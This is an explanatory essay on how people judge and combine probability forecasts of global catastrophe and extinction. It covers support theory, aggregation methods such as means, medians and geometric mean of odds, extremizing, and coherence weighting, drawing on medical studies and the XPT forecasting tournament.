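| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
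| He survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these will happen, but the averages sum to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. The averages for the three outcomes in which he dies within ten years sum to 95%, which implies an average hazard rate of 30% a year. The physicians who judged his chance of living more than ten years implied only a 31% chance of death by then, or 3.7% a year. An analyst would get a rate eight times as high from the questions about death as from the question about survival.

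The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which makes it less plausible that they took the question as a hint that their own outcome was likely. Being asked about a single outcome also doesn't seem to have been enough to make them overestimate it. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient, half were asked for the chance that he would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. On average, they answered 78% and 21%. These sum to 99%, as support theory predicts for two outcomes, since neither question lumps several alternatives together.

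The probabilities people give for two complementary outcomes don't always sum to 100%. For example, people's answers to the "live to" and "die by" survival questions disagreed. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001) found sums both above and below 100%, and extended support theory to allow for them. In an earlier experiment, some people judged the chance that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the chance that gasoline freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The average answers summed to less than 100%, perhaps because people who knew little about either liquid saw little evidence for whichever statement they had to judge.

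### How the choice of categories affects the answer

Even when probabilities have to sum to 100%, the list of categories can change them. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into four categories, a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

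Redelmeier and colleagues think the longer list reminded doctors of diagnoses or made them more prominent. But the figures for gastroenteritis are also close to equal shares (33% for one of three categories and 17% for one of six). People may start by dividing the probability equally and then adjust too little, which Craig Fox and Rottenstreich called partition priming in 2003. This can't be the whole explanation, because doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, where an equal share would have been 33%.

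The same habit could distort a forecast's hazard rates. In an invented example, a forecaster divides 100% among periods, and each of her answers lies a tenth of the way from her belief to an equal share. One version of the survey offers four categories, and the other offers eight because it splits 2051–2100 into five decades.

| | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | None by 2100 | Rate per year, 2031–2050 | Rate per year, 2051–2100 |
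|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 1% | 4% | 5% | 90% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Four categories | 3.4% | 6.1% | 7% | 83.5% | 0.33% | 0.16% |
| Eight categories | 2.15% | 4.85% | 10.75% | 82.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The danger seems to halve after 2050 when the question lists four categories, but seems constant when it lists eight. Both sets of answers are coherent, so no consistency check would catch the problem. Asking about each horizon separately avoids giving forecasters a list to divide equally, but the parts may then sum to the wrong total.

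### Noisy answers near zero

Careless answers could instead explain why the parts add up to more than the whole, even if the descriptions bring no evidence to mind. As with survival chances close to 100%, there is much more room for error on one side, so careless answers about a tiny risk will be too high on average. Each further question about a small risk adds another such error to the total.

In a simple version, a person bases her judgement on many pieces of evidence and misreads each one with probability d. If the true probability is p, her average answer is d + (1 − 2d)p, which is always closer to 50% than p is. When she judges n mutually exclusive parts separately, the sum of her answers exceeds her answer for the whole by (n − 1)d on average. Suppose the chance of a first catastrophe is 0.5% in each decade of a century, or 5% in total, and d is 1%. Her average answers will be 1.49%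 for each decade, which add up to 14.9%, but 5.9% for the century as a whole. If the survey had asked about two half-centuries instead of ten decades, the gap would have been one percentage point instead of nine.

With only two possible outcomes, the errors cancel and the answers sum to 100%, so the medical students' answers fit this explanation too. But for the four heart attack outcomes to sum to 164%, d would have to be 32%, and then no average answer could be below 32%. The physicians gave 14% and 26% for two of the outcomes. Even a sum of 134%, at the bottom of the confidence interval, would require d to be 17%, still above the physicians' lowest answer. Noise that is the same for every question therefore can't account for the heart attack forecasts by itself.

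Noise is a much more plausible explanation for catastrophe forecasts, where an error rate of 1% is enough to triple the total for the decades. If support theory is right, listing the decades within a single question about the century should raise the forecast, but if the problem is only noise, the list should make no difference.

### Distinguishing subadditivity from horizon insensitivity

Suppose a forecaster gives 4% for a first catastrophe in 2027–2050, 5% for one in 2051–2100, and 5% for a catastrophe by 2100. Her answer for the whole period should be 9%. Her three answers could reflect either subadditivity, where she saw less evidence when the question lumped the periods together, or horizon insensitivity, where she gives about 5% for any long period.

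The most useful extra question keeps the same horizon but names its parts: "What is the probability that at least one global catastrophe happens by 31 December 2100, whether the first one comes in 2027–2050 or in 2051–2100?" If her answer rises to around 9%, lumping the periods together was probably the problem. If it stays at 5%, she is more likely to be ignoring the length of the period. Neither result is conclusive. Her answer might stay at 5% even if lumping was the problem, because Rottenstreich and Tversky's work suggests that separate answers can add up to more than the total even when the question lists the parts. It might also rise because the new wording reminds her how long the period is.

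A second test can change the length of the period without changing the number of parts. Researchers could ask one random group for the chance that the first catastrophe happens in 2051–2060, and another for the chance that it happens in 2051–2100. Each question asks about one period, so nearly equal answers would suggest that people are neglecting its length. The study of Assad's government couldn't separate the explanations this way because it asked only about periods that began immediately.

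### Causes of extinction in the 2022 tournament

Support theory suggests that forecasts for separate causes of extinction will sum to more than the forecast for extinction from any cause. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for separate causes sum to less than their median for the total. The tournament asked about the total separately, so it isn't a sum of the other answers. The named causes in this table are AI, nuclear weapons and natural events, plus engineered and natural pathogens for 2100 only.

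| Outcome | Sum of named causes | Stated total | Named causes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0015% | 0.01% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.041% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.47% | 1% | 47% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.51% | 0.85% | 60% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 2.6% | 3.85% | 67% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8.0% | 9.05% | 88% |

Hadshar explains that the organisers asked about biological catastrophes only in a follow-up survey, because the tournament's funders worried that such questions could spread dangerous information. Leaving them out of the main tournament probably explains much of the gap for catastrophes in 2030 and 2050. The main tournament did ask about pathogens that kill more than 1% of people, and by 2100 the forecasts for those were about four times as high as for pathogens that kill more than 10%. If the ratio were the same at earlier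 horizons, the named causes would make up 81% of the total for 2030 and 86% for 2050.

Biological risk is too small to explain the gap for extinction, because it adds only 0.012 percentage points by 2100. Even if that figure were ten times higher, the named causes would sum to 0.58%.

Some of the remainder must come from causes that the tournament didn't name. Hadshar compares the forecasts with the estimates in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. The same five causes account for about 13.4 percentage points of that, leaving about a fifth of the total risk for everything else. Ord's definition covers more than extinction, but his estimates show that a forecaster can reasonably assign a substantial share of the risk to other dangers.

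In the superforecasters' medians, unnamed causes account for more than half of the extinction risk by 2100, and the timing of that risk is strange. Taken literally, the medians imply a risk from these causes of about 0.0125% a year in 2031–2050 and less than 0.006% a year afterwards. If the causes are mostly technologies that nobody has thought of yet, the risk should presumably grow over time.

Medians could produce such a pattern even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people each give 1% to a different cause of extinction and 0.01% to each of the other two causes. All three put the total at 1.02%, but the median for every cause is 0.01%, so the medians sum to 0.03%. Means would add up correctly in this example, but medians can sum to too little or too much. Comparing each person's total with the sum of their own answers in the raw forecasts would show whether the forecasters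 are coherent.

Rounding may also contribute, since the stated totals of 0.01%, 0.3% and 1% are all round numbers. A superforecaster who had worked out a tiny probability for each cause might still have entered 1% for the total because it felt suitably small. Rounding could explain a factor-of-two discrepancy for 2100 better than a factor-of-seven discrepancy for 2050.

It's also possible that forecasters judge causes of extinction much as people judged the freezing points of alcohol and gasoline. They may see little evidence for any particular way humanity could die out, and give each a very low probability, while still feeling that something could go badly wrong. This is speculative, but it would make their estimate of the total risk more reasonable than the sum of their estimates for each cause.

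Forecasts on the site Metaculus once had a similar gap. Those for separate causes of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population, summed to about 14%, while the community's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was about 24%. A sum below the total is more surprising because more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100, so forecasts for the separate causes could coherently sum to more than the total. But the 14% came from forecasts that the site had weighted by track record, while the 24% was unweighted, and the weighted forecast for any cause was lower. Different people also answered each question. Because of these differences, the data are weak evidence about how individuals reason.

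### Choosing which risks to reduce

Naming specific possibilities can change people's decisions as well as their probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also listed four other diagnoses, including an infection inside the skull.

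The most probable risk doesn't necessarily deserve the most money. Hadshar reports that XPT superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of 100 new researchers, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first when they were allocating $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on these risks. Hadshar suggests they considered AI underfunded at the margin.

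Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide a budget among several independent risks. Since any one of them could end humanity, the aim is to maximise the chance of surviving them all, which is the product of the separate survival probabilities:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

Here sᵢ is the chance of surviving risk i without further spending, vᵢ is the money spent on it, and aᵢ is how much each unit of money raises that chance. Elga and colleagues prove that the best allocation depends on the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ. Risks with a lower ratio should get more money, and those with a high enough ratio should get none.

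For example, suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one disaster and a 20% chance of surviving another, and each $25 million spent on either disaster raises the chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points. Splitting $100 million equally gives a 60% × 40%, or 24%, chance of surviving both. Spending $25 million on the first and $75 million on the second gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. Money does more good where survival is less likely, because the same increase is proportionally larger.

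In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided a hypothetical $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They spent more on risks that money could reduce more, but responded too little to differences in the chance of survival.

Another 1,289 people saw the same problems with different wording. One version described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it happens. A second version also stated how many times larger the chance of avoiding it would become if the whole budget went to that risk. Neither version improved the allocations, and 59% of those who saw the second version failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

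How much these mistakes matter depends on the size of the risks. The survival probabilities in the experiments ranged from 1% to 99%, but the XPT superforecasters' median chance of avoiding extinction was above 99% for each named cause. With chances that high, the ratio depends almost entirely on how much the money achieves, so underreacting to the chance of survival would do little harm. Spreading the money too evenly could still be wasteful. Under the experiment's assumption that every dollar achieves as much as the last, the best plan for such small risks would nearly always be to spend the whole budget on one of them. In reality, returns usually diminish, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge, so some spreading is sensible.

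They recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so that nobody has to combine the effects in their head. They haven't yet tested this, and their participants were members of the public, not policymakers. The same approach could help people judge risk across several time periods, because the survival probabilities for each period also have to be multiplied.

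## How methods of combining forecasts change the hazard rates

Survey organisers usually publish one combined forecast for each horizon, so readers who want yearly risks have to calculate them from those figures. The method of combining forecasts can create a trend in these yearly risks that no forecaster expects. Suppose a pessimist thinks the hazard rate is 1% a year, an optimist thinks it is 0.01% a year, and both expect it to stay the same. The table shows the results of combining their forecasts with six methods. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

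| | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Rate per year, years 0–10 | Years 10–50 | Years 50–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 9.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Optimist | 0.10% | 0.50% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Mean of the probabilities | 4.8% | 19.9% | 32.1% | 0.49% | 0.43% | 0.33% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 5.4% | 11.6% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
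| Geometric mean of odds, then squared | 0.011% | 0.32% | 1.7% | 0.0011% | 0.0079% | 0.028% |
| Mean of the rates | 4.9% | 22.3% | 39.6% | 0.505% | 0.505% | 0.505% |
| Geometric mean of the rates | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Mean of the dates | 0.20% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.020% | 0.020% | 0.020% |

The chance of a catastrophe within a century ranges from 1.7% to 39.6%, and the yearly risk can fall, rise or stay level.

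With all of these methods, and with the median, the combined cumulative probability can't fall as the horizon lengthens, provided that no individual forecast falls and the same people have the same weights at every horizon. If the pessimist skips the hundred-year question, for example, the mean drops from 19.9% at fifty years to 1.0% at a hundred.

Leaving out answers of zero can also make the combined probability fall as the horizon lengthens. Suppose three forecasters give 0%, 1% and 1% for the next ten years, and 0.001%, 1% and 1% for the next fifty. If an analyst drops the zero, the geometric mean is 1% for ten years but 0.1% for fifty. A forecaster excluded at one horizon should be excluded at all of them.

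### The mean

Additivity is harder to preserve, but taking the mean keeps it. The pessimist gives a 29.8% chance of a first catastrophe in years ten to fifty and the optimist gives 0.4%, which average 15.1%. That equals the difference between the combined forecasts of 19.9% for fifty years and 4.8% for ten.

The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with at least three possible outcomes, only a weighted average of the probabilities is guaranteed to give the same result whether we add up outcomes before or after combining the forecasts. Two horizons are enough for the theorem to apply, because the catastrophe can happen before the first, happen between the two, or not happen by the second.

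*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a similar result that, with more than two outcomes, only weighted means satisfy two other conditions. The first is that when all members give the same forecast, the group's forecast matches it. The second is that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. A question about one horizon has just two outcomes, yes and no, so many other methods also satisfy both conditions.

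One objection is that combining forecasts question by question can waste information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a Mr. X who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, Mr. X should ignore that professor's view on where Nixon lives. A mean with weights fixed in advance can't do this. For catastrophe forecasts, the remedy is to choose the weights after looking at each person's full set of answers, then use the same weights for every horizon, which keeps the result additive.

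The case for the mean is strongest when one forecaster is right and we don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that averaging the probabilities is then correct. The combined rate falls over time just as it does for one person who is unsure of the rate, so the fall isn't evidence that anyone expects the world to become safer.

One high answer can dominate the mean. A commenter on the same post gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1%, which makes a terrible bet look good. In the example with two forecasters, the pessimist's forecast accounts for 99% of the ten-year figure.

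### The median

The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so we need a third forecaster. Suppose she expects a dangerous technology to arrive in a few decades.

| | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 9.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| Optimist | 0.10% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| Third forecaster | 0.05% | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 0.10% | 10% | 63.2% |
| Whose forecast it is | Optimist | Third forecaster | Pessimist |

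The median forecast comes from a different person at each horizon. Together, the medians imply a hazard rate of 0.01% a year in the first decade, 0.26% in years ten to fifty and 1.8% after that, a 180-fold rise. The third forecaster expects an even steeper rise, but the other two expect none.

Medians don't reliably add up across periods or across causes of extinction. The medians of the three individual forecasts for each period are 0.1%, 9.95% and 23.9%, which sum to 33.9%, but the median for the whole century is 63.2%.

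The argument for medians is that a few extreme answers can't move them far. The Philadelphia Fed gives this reason for reporting the median in its survey of economic forecasters, although it acknowledges that it had long done so without a rigorous test. Hadshar also reports medians for the XPT. Medians suit that tournament because some people gave a zero chance of extinction, and a median treats a zero like any other low answer. On the tournament's resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasters.

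Medians also give the same answer whether we combine probabilities or dates, provided the group has an odd number of members. If the median probability reaches 10% after fifty years, as it does here, the median of the dates at which each person's probability reaches 10% is also fifty years away. Means give very different answers in the two cases.

### The geometric mean of odds

This method multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root for n forecasters, and converts the result back to a probability:

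combined odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n).

The forecasting group Samotsvety uses the geometric mean of odds for risks that depend mostly on judgement, and the best available model for others, such as volcanoes. Its members estimated the chance that various dangers would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. For AI, six of them said 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of odds is 9.7%, which implies a hazard rate of 1.0% a year, while the ordinary mean is 17.3%, which implies 1.9% a year.

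The difference between methods is greater when forecasts span many orders of magnitude. Three Samotsvety members put the probability of an alien invasion at 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. The group's combined figure is 0.00014%, and the arithmetic mean would be almost 250 times as high.

Advocates of the geometric mean like its sensitivity to very low forecasts. If the optimist's rate were 0.001% a year instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean of the ten-year forecasts would still be 4.8%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.0% to 0.32%. The lower figure makes sense if the optimist has strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an unreliable source can have an unlimited effect on the group's forecast. A single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero, whatever everyone else says.

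A more theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it treats new evidence consistently. Suppose both forecasters learn something that doubles each one's odds of a catastrophe within the century. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, so the result is the same whether we combine the forecasts before or after the news. Statisticians call such a method *externally Bayesian*. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities does not have this property. Doubling the odds of the combined 32.1% gives 48.6%, but averaging the two revised forecasts gives 39.7%.

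*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no formula can be both additive in McConway's sense and externally Bayesian. It also reports that the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek doubted that failing either condition matters much. They argued that a combined forecast needn't behave like one person's belief because it isn't one. That is fair if the forecast only summarizes opinion. But a government that plans with the combined figures has to treat them as one set of beliefs, and contradictions between them can lead to inconsistent plans.

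In this example, the geometric mean of odds makes the combined yearly risk rise because the pessimist's odds grow faster than her probability. From the ten-year horizon to the hundred-year horizon, her probability grows by a factor of 6.6 and her odds by a factor of 16. If both forecasters' rates were a hundred times lower, odds and probabilities would be nearly equal and the combined rate would be almost constant. The distortion is therefore small for most extinction forecasts but can be large for more likely catastrophes.

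Additivity also fails at low probabilities. Suppose two people both see a 1% chance of catastrophe within a century. One puts 0.9% in the first half and 0.1% in the second, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the log odds of their forecasts gives 0.3% for each half, which adds up to 0.6% rather than the 1% they both gave. *Average probabilities, not log odds* has a similar example with three exclusive events, one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The combined probability of each event is 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

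Commenters on that post suggest scaling the results to sum to 100%. The post's author replies that scaling makes the probability of an event depend on which other questions the survey asked. For time horizons, this can even reverse the trend. The next table applies the method to the pessimist and the optimist in three ways. The last two rows show the result of taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each outcome on a list and then scaling these means to sum to 100%.

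| Questions combined | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Rate per year, years 0–10 | Years 10–50 | Years 50–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each horizon separately | 1.0% | 5.4% | 11.6% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| A list of the three periods and "later or never" | 1.4% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| A list of every decade, without end | 4.9% | 22.3% | 39.6% | 0.505% | 0.505% | 0.505% |

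The two forecasters' beliefs don't change from row to row. The yearly risk rises if we treat each horizon as its own question, falls if we use a list of four outcomes, and stays level at a much higher value if we list every decade. Scaling makes each row's list coherent, but the method doesn't include a rule for choosing the list.

The list version does have one advantage, described in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015). It gives the same answer whether we rule out some outcomes before or after combining the forecasts. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the list of four outcomes gives a 10.2% chance of one in the next ninety years either way. With the mean, updating the combined forecast gives 28.7%, while averaging the two updated forecasts gives 30.1%.

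This isn't necessarily a fault in the mean. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, someone who thinks one of the two forecasters is right should trust the optimist a little more. Updating the combined forecast makes that adjustment automatically, while going back to equal weights ignores the evidence from that decade.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power above one. It keeps cumulative probabilities in the right order, but it breaks additivity and makes small risks grow much faster over time.

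Suppose a group forecasts a 1% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and a 2% chance within twenty, so the risk is about the same in each decade. Squaring the odds turns these forecasts into 0.0102% and 0.0416%, which makes the second decade about three times as risky as the first. If the survey had also asked for the probability that the first catastrophe would happen in the second decade, the group's answer of 1% would have become 0.0102%, and the forecasts for the two decades would sum to about half of the twenty-year forecast.

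If a small cumulative risk grows in proportion to time t, raising its odds to the power d makes the hazard rate grow roughly as t^(d − 1). Squaring the odds turns a constant hazard rate into one that rises linearly. A power of 1.5 makes the second decade about 1.8 times as risky as the first.

Raising the odds to a power could easily change how we read real forecasts. The XPT superforecasters' medians for nuclear catastrophe imply a yearly rate that falls by a third after 2050. If we raise the odds to the power 1.5, the rate rises by about 8% instead.

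*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives the usual case for extremizing, which means moving the combined forecast further from 50%. First, random errors tend to push the average forecast towards 50%. Second, each forecaster stays closer to 50% because she knows she lacks some of the evidence, although the group as a whole may have it. The first reason applies to the mean but not to the median, and arguably not to the geometric mean of odds. The second applies to all three.

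If random errors are the problem, some steepening may be a correction, since such errors inflate the smallest forecasts most and these are usually for the shortest horizons. The argument about shared evidence doesn't justify pushing every forecast away from 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with two experts who each find independent evidence and arrive at 25%. Combining their evidence should give 10% if both started from 50%, but 50% if both started from 10%.

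A reasonable starting point for a catastrophe is far below 50% and rises with the horizon. Suppose the forecasters who said 1% for ten years and 2% for twenty started from 0.5% and 1%. For each horizon, we can divide their odds by the starting odds, square the result, and multiply it by the starting odds. The forecasts become 2.0% and 4.0%, so the risk rises in both decades but remains almost equal between them. Choosing the starting point is difficult because catastrophe forecasters may not share one.

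### Averaging rates or dates

Another approach is to calculate each forecaster's hazard rates, average them within each period, and build a cumulative forecast from the averages. Any set of non-negative rates produces a coherent forecast, so cumulative risk never falls and additivity holds. But the resulting interval probabilities usually differ from the average of the forecasters' own interval probabilities. For years ten to fifty, averaging the rates gives 17.4%, compared with the forecasters' average of 15.1%.

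Dietrich and List (2013) offer a general argument for working in this order. When some events are basic and others follow from them, it can make sense to combine opinions about the basic events and derive the rest. Yearly risks are a natural basis if forecasters think about the danger year by year, but a poor one if a forecaster started with a figure for the whole century and never considered the years within it. Dietrich and List's results also concern the probabilities of events, not hazard rates, so they don't settle which kind of average to use.

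The arithmetic mean of the two rates is 0.505% a year, about five times the geometric mean of 0.1%. Using the arithmetic mean gives a higher risk for the century than averaging the probabilities does (39.6% compared with 32.1%), because it holds the rate constant instead of giving the lower forecast more weight as years pass without a catastrophe. The geometric mean treats the hundredfold disagreement more evenly, since it is ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher one. But if one forecaster's answers imply no risk in a period, perhaps because she rounded her probabilities for two horizons to the same number, the geometric mean for that period is zero whatever the others forecast.

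The arithmetic mean of the rates also works better than the geometric mean when forecasts are split by cause. Suppose the pessimist divides her 1% into 0.9% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, while the optimist divides her 0.01% into 0.001% from AI and 0.009% from nuclear war. The geometric mean is 0.03% for each cause, which adds up to 0.06%, but the geometric mean of the two totals is 0.1%. The arithmetic means for the two causes add up to the arithmetic mean of the totals.

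Another method is to average the dates at which the forecasts reach a given cumulative probability, rather than the probabilities themselves. The pessimist's cumulative probability reaches 10% after 10.5 years and the optimist's after 1,054 years, so the mean date is 532 years away. Averaging the dates for every probability gives a coherent forecast with a constant rate of 0.02% a year. The optimist dominates this mean because her dates are so distant, whereas the pessimist dominates a mean of probabilities. The geometric mean of the dates is 105 years, which gives a rate of 0.1% a year, the same as the geometric mean of the rates.

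This method, like survey questions that ask for dates, works best for events that forecasters consider likely. If even one person thinks the chance of a catastrophe will never reach 10%, the group has no mean date, though it still has a median date if more than half of its members can name one.

### Choosing a method

When the forecasts are for a single date, additivity hardly constrains the choice of method, so the choice should depend mainly on accuracy. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default when the forecasters have thought carefully about their answers and none of them has answered zero. The median is safer when some answers look careless. The arithmetic mean is better if the forecasters represent rival theories, one of which is probably right, especially when the user will multiply the combined probability by the size of a loss.

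The mean should be used for a full curve, or for any set of dates, periods and causes that have to fit together. Each forecaster's answers should be coherent before they are averaged, and each forecaster's weight should stay the same throughout. If a few extreme forecasters dominate the result, it is better to lower their weight at every horizon than to switch methods at some horizons. Anyone publishing the curve should explain that disagreement among forecasters can by itself make the yearly risk fall over time.

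An analyst can calculate yearly rates for each forecaster and report the median and spread in each period. To see whether the group expects the danger to change, the analyst can divide each forecaster's later rate by their earlier one and take the median of those ratios. The pessimist and the optimist each have a ratio of 1, although the mean of their probabilities implies a rate that falls by a third.

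## Whether repair and weighting make group forecasts more accurate

A weighted mean of coherent forecasts is also coherent if each forecaster's weight is the same at every horizon. An analyst can therefore give some forecasters more influence without creating contradictions, but needs a reason to trust those forecasters more. The usual reason is a good track record, which nobody has for global catastrophes. Coherence weighting doesn't require one, because it gives more weight to people whose own answers contradict each other less.

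### How coherence weighting works

The analyst first repairs each person's answers, which also gives that person's incoherence score, ι. The analyst then turns each score into a weight and uses the weights to average the repaired forecasts. Collins and colleagues compare three formulas for the weight and prefer an exponential one:

w = exp(−βι).

The analyst chooses β. At zero, everyone has the same weight, and at very large values, only the most coherent people count. In this example, β is 10, and three people each estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, a first catastrophe in 2031–2050, and a catastrophe by 2050.

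| Forecaster | Answers | Repaired answers | Incoherence score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2%, 3%, 5% | 2%, 3%, 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Eli | 5%, 10%, 9% | 3%, 8%, 11% | 0.035 | 0.71 |
| Fay | 10%, 20%, 15% | 5%, 15%, 20% | 0.087 | 0.42 |

The choice of β can matter a great deal.

| | By 2030 | First in 2031–2050 | By 2050 | Rate per year, 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.33% | 8.67% | 12.00% | 0.47% |
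| β = 1 | 3.29% | 8.49% | 11.78% | 0.46% |
| β = 10 | 2.93% | 7.03% | 9.96% | 0.38% |
| β = 100 | 2.03% | 3.15% | 5.18% | 0.16% |

The other two formulas are less flexible. One compares each score with the worst in the group, so the least coherent person always gets a weight of zero, even if her contradiction is tiny. The other uses only people's ranks, so the gaps between their scores don't affect the weights.

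All three formulas give more weight to people who give low probabilities, which is a drawback for catastrophe forecasts. If Fay had answered 1%, 2% and 1.5%, she would have made the same logical mistake on a smaller scale, but her weight would be 0.92 instead of 0.42. In a group made up of these two versions of Fay, the repaired forecasts for 2050 are 20% and 2%. Equal weights give 11%, a β of 10 gives 7.7%, and a β of 100 gives almost exactly 2%. The group's forecast falls even though neither version reasoned better. A score based on ratios would be the same for both, since in each case the probabilities for the two periods sum to twice the stated total, but it would be very sensitive to rounding when the probabilities are small.

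### Stocks, basketball and an election

Predd and colleagues repaired the stock forecasts of 47 business students and four other sets of forecasts, from 160 people in total. Each person judged ten simple events and 24 combinations, such as one event happening and another not. The table shows the effect of repair without weighting on average Brier scores, where lower is better. For the last column, the program repaired everyone's answers together as one large set.

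| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person's answers repaired | Simple average | All answers repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

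Repairing each person's answers reduced the Brier penalty by 9% to 19%, though this kind of repair always lowers the total penalty. In all five sets, it also widened the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and the average they gave to events that didn't. A wider gap is better, and repair doesn't guarantee it.

Repairing all the answers together beat the simple average every time, by 3% to 14%. This is the more useful comparison for someone who already plans to average the forecasts.

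The gains would probably be smaller in a catastrophe survey. The stock and housing forecasters started out scoring worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, so they had a lot of room to improve. They also answered many linked questions about fairly likely events. Fay's contradiction is severe for a catastrophe forecast, but repairing it lowers her penalty by only 0.0025 per question, about an eighth of the smallest average gain from individual repair in the table.

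In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues presented a way to average forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. They report that on real forecasts it did about as well as rival methods, or better. Letting people skip questions would help in catastrophe surveys, where a nuclear expert may have nothing useful to add about pandemics.

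*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) added weights to repair, using nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by either of two measures of their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than repair without weights did. All the forecasts concerned one election, so if the same national swing decided many of the outcomes, there were far fewer independent tests than half a million.

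Forcing forecasts to be consistent can also make them less accurate. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) compares direct forecasts of what an adversary will do with four ways of rebuilding the forecast from judgements about its parts. Three of the four were more accurate than the direct forecasts. The fourth, which also enforced consistency, produced very extreme probabilities and did worse.

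### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

The clearest evidence on weighting comes from questions with known answers. For *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked 58 psychology students to judge how likely each of four related statements was to be true, on each of 60 topics. One topic's statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In one experiment, the four statements came one after another. In the other, students went through all the other topics before returning to the same one.

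Collins and colleagues reanalysed these two experiments along with four others, in which 2,858 people solved puzzles about two species of turtle. For example, participants learned how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene, then estimated how common the gene was among all the turtles. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gave one right answer to each puzzle.

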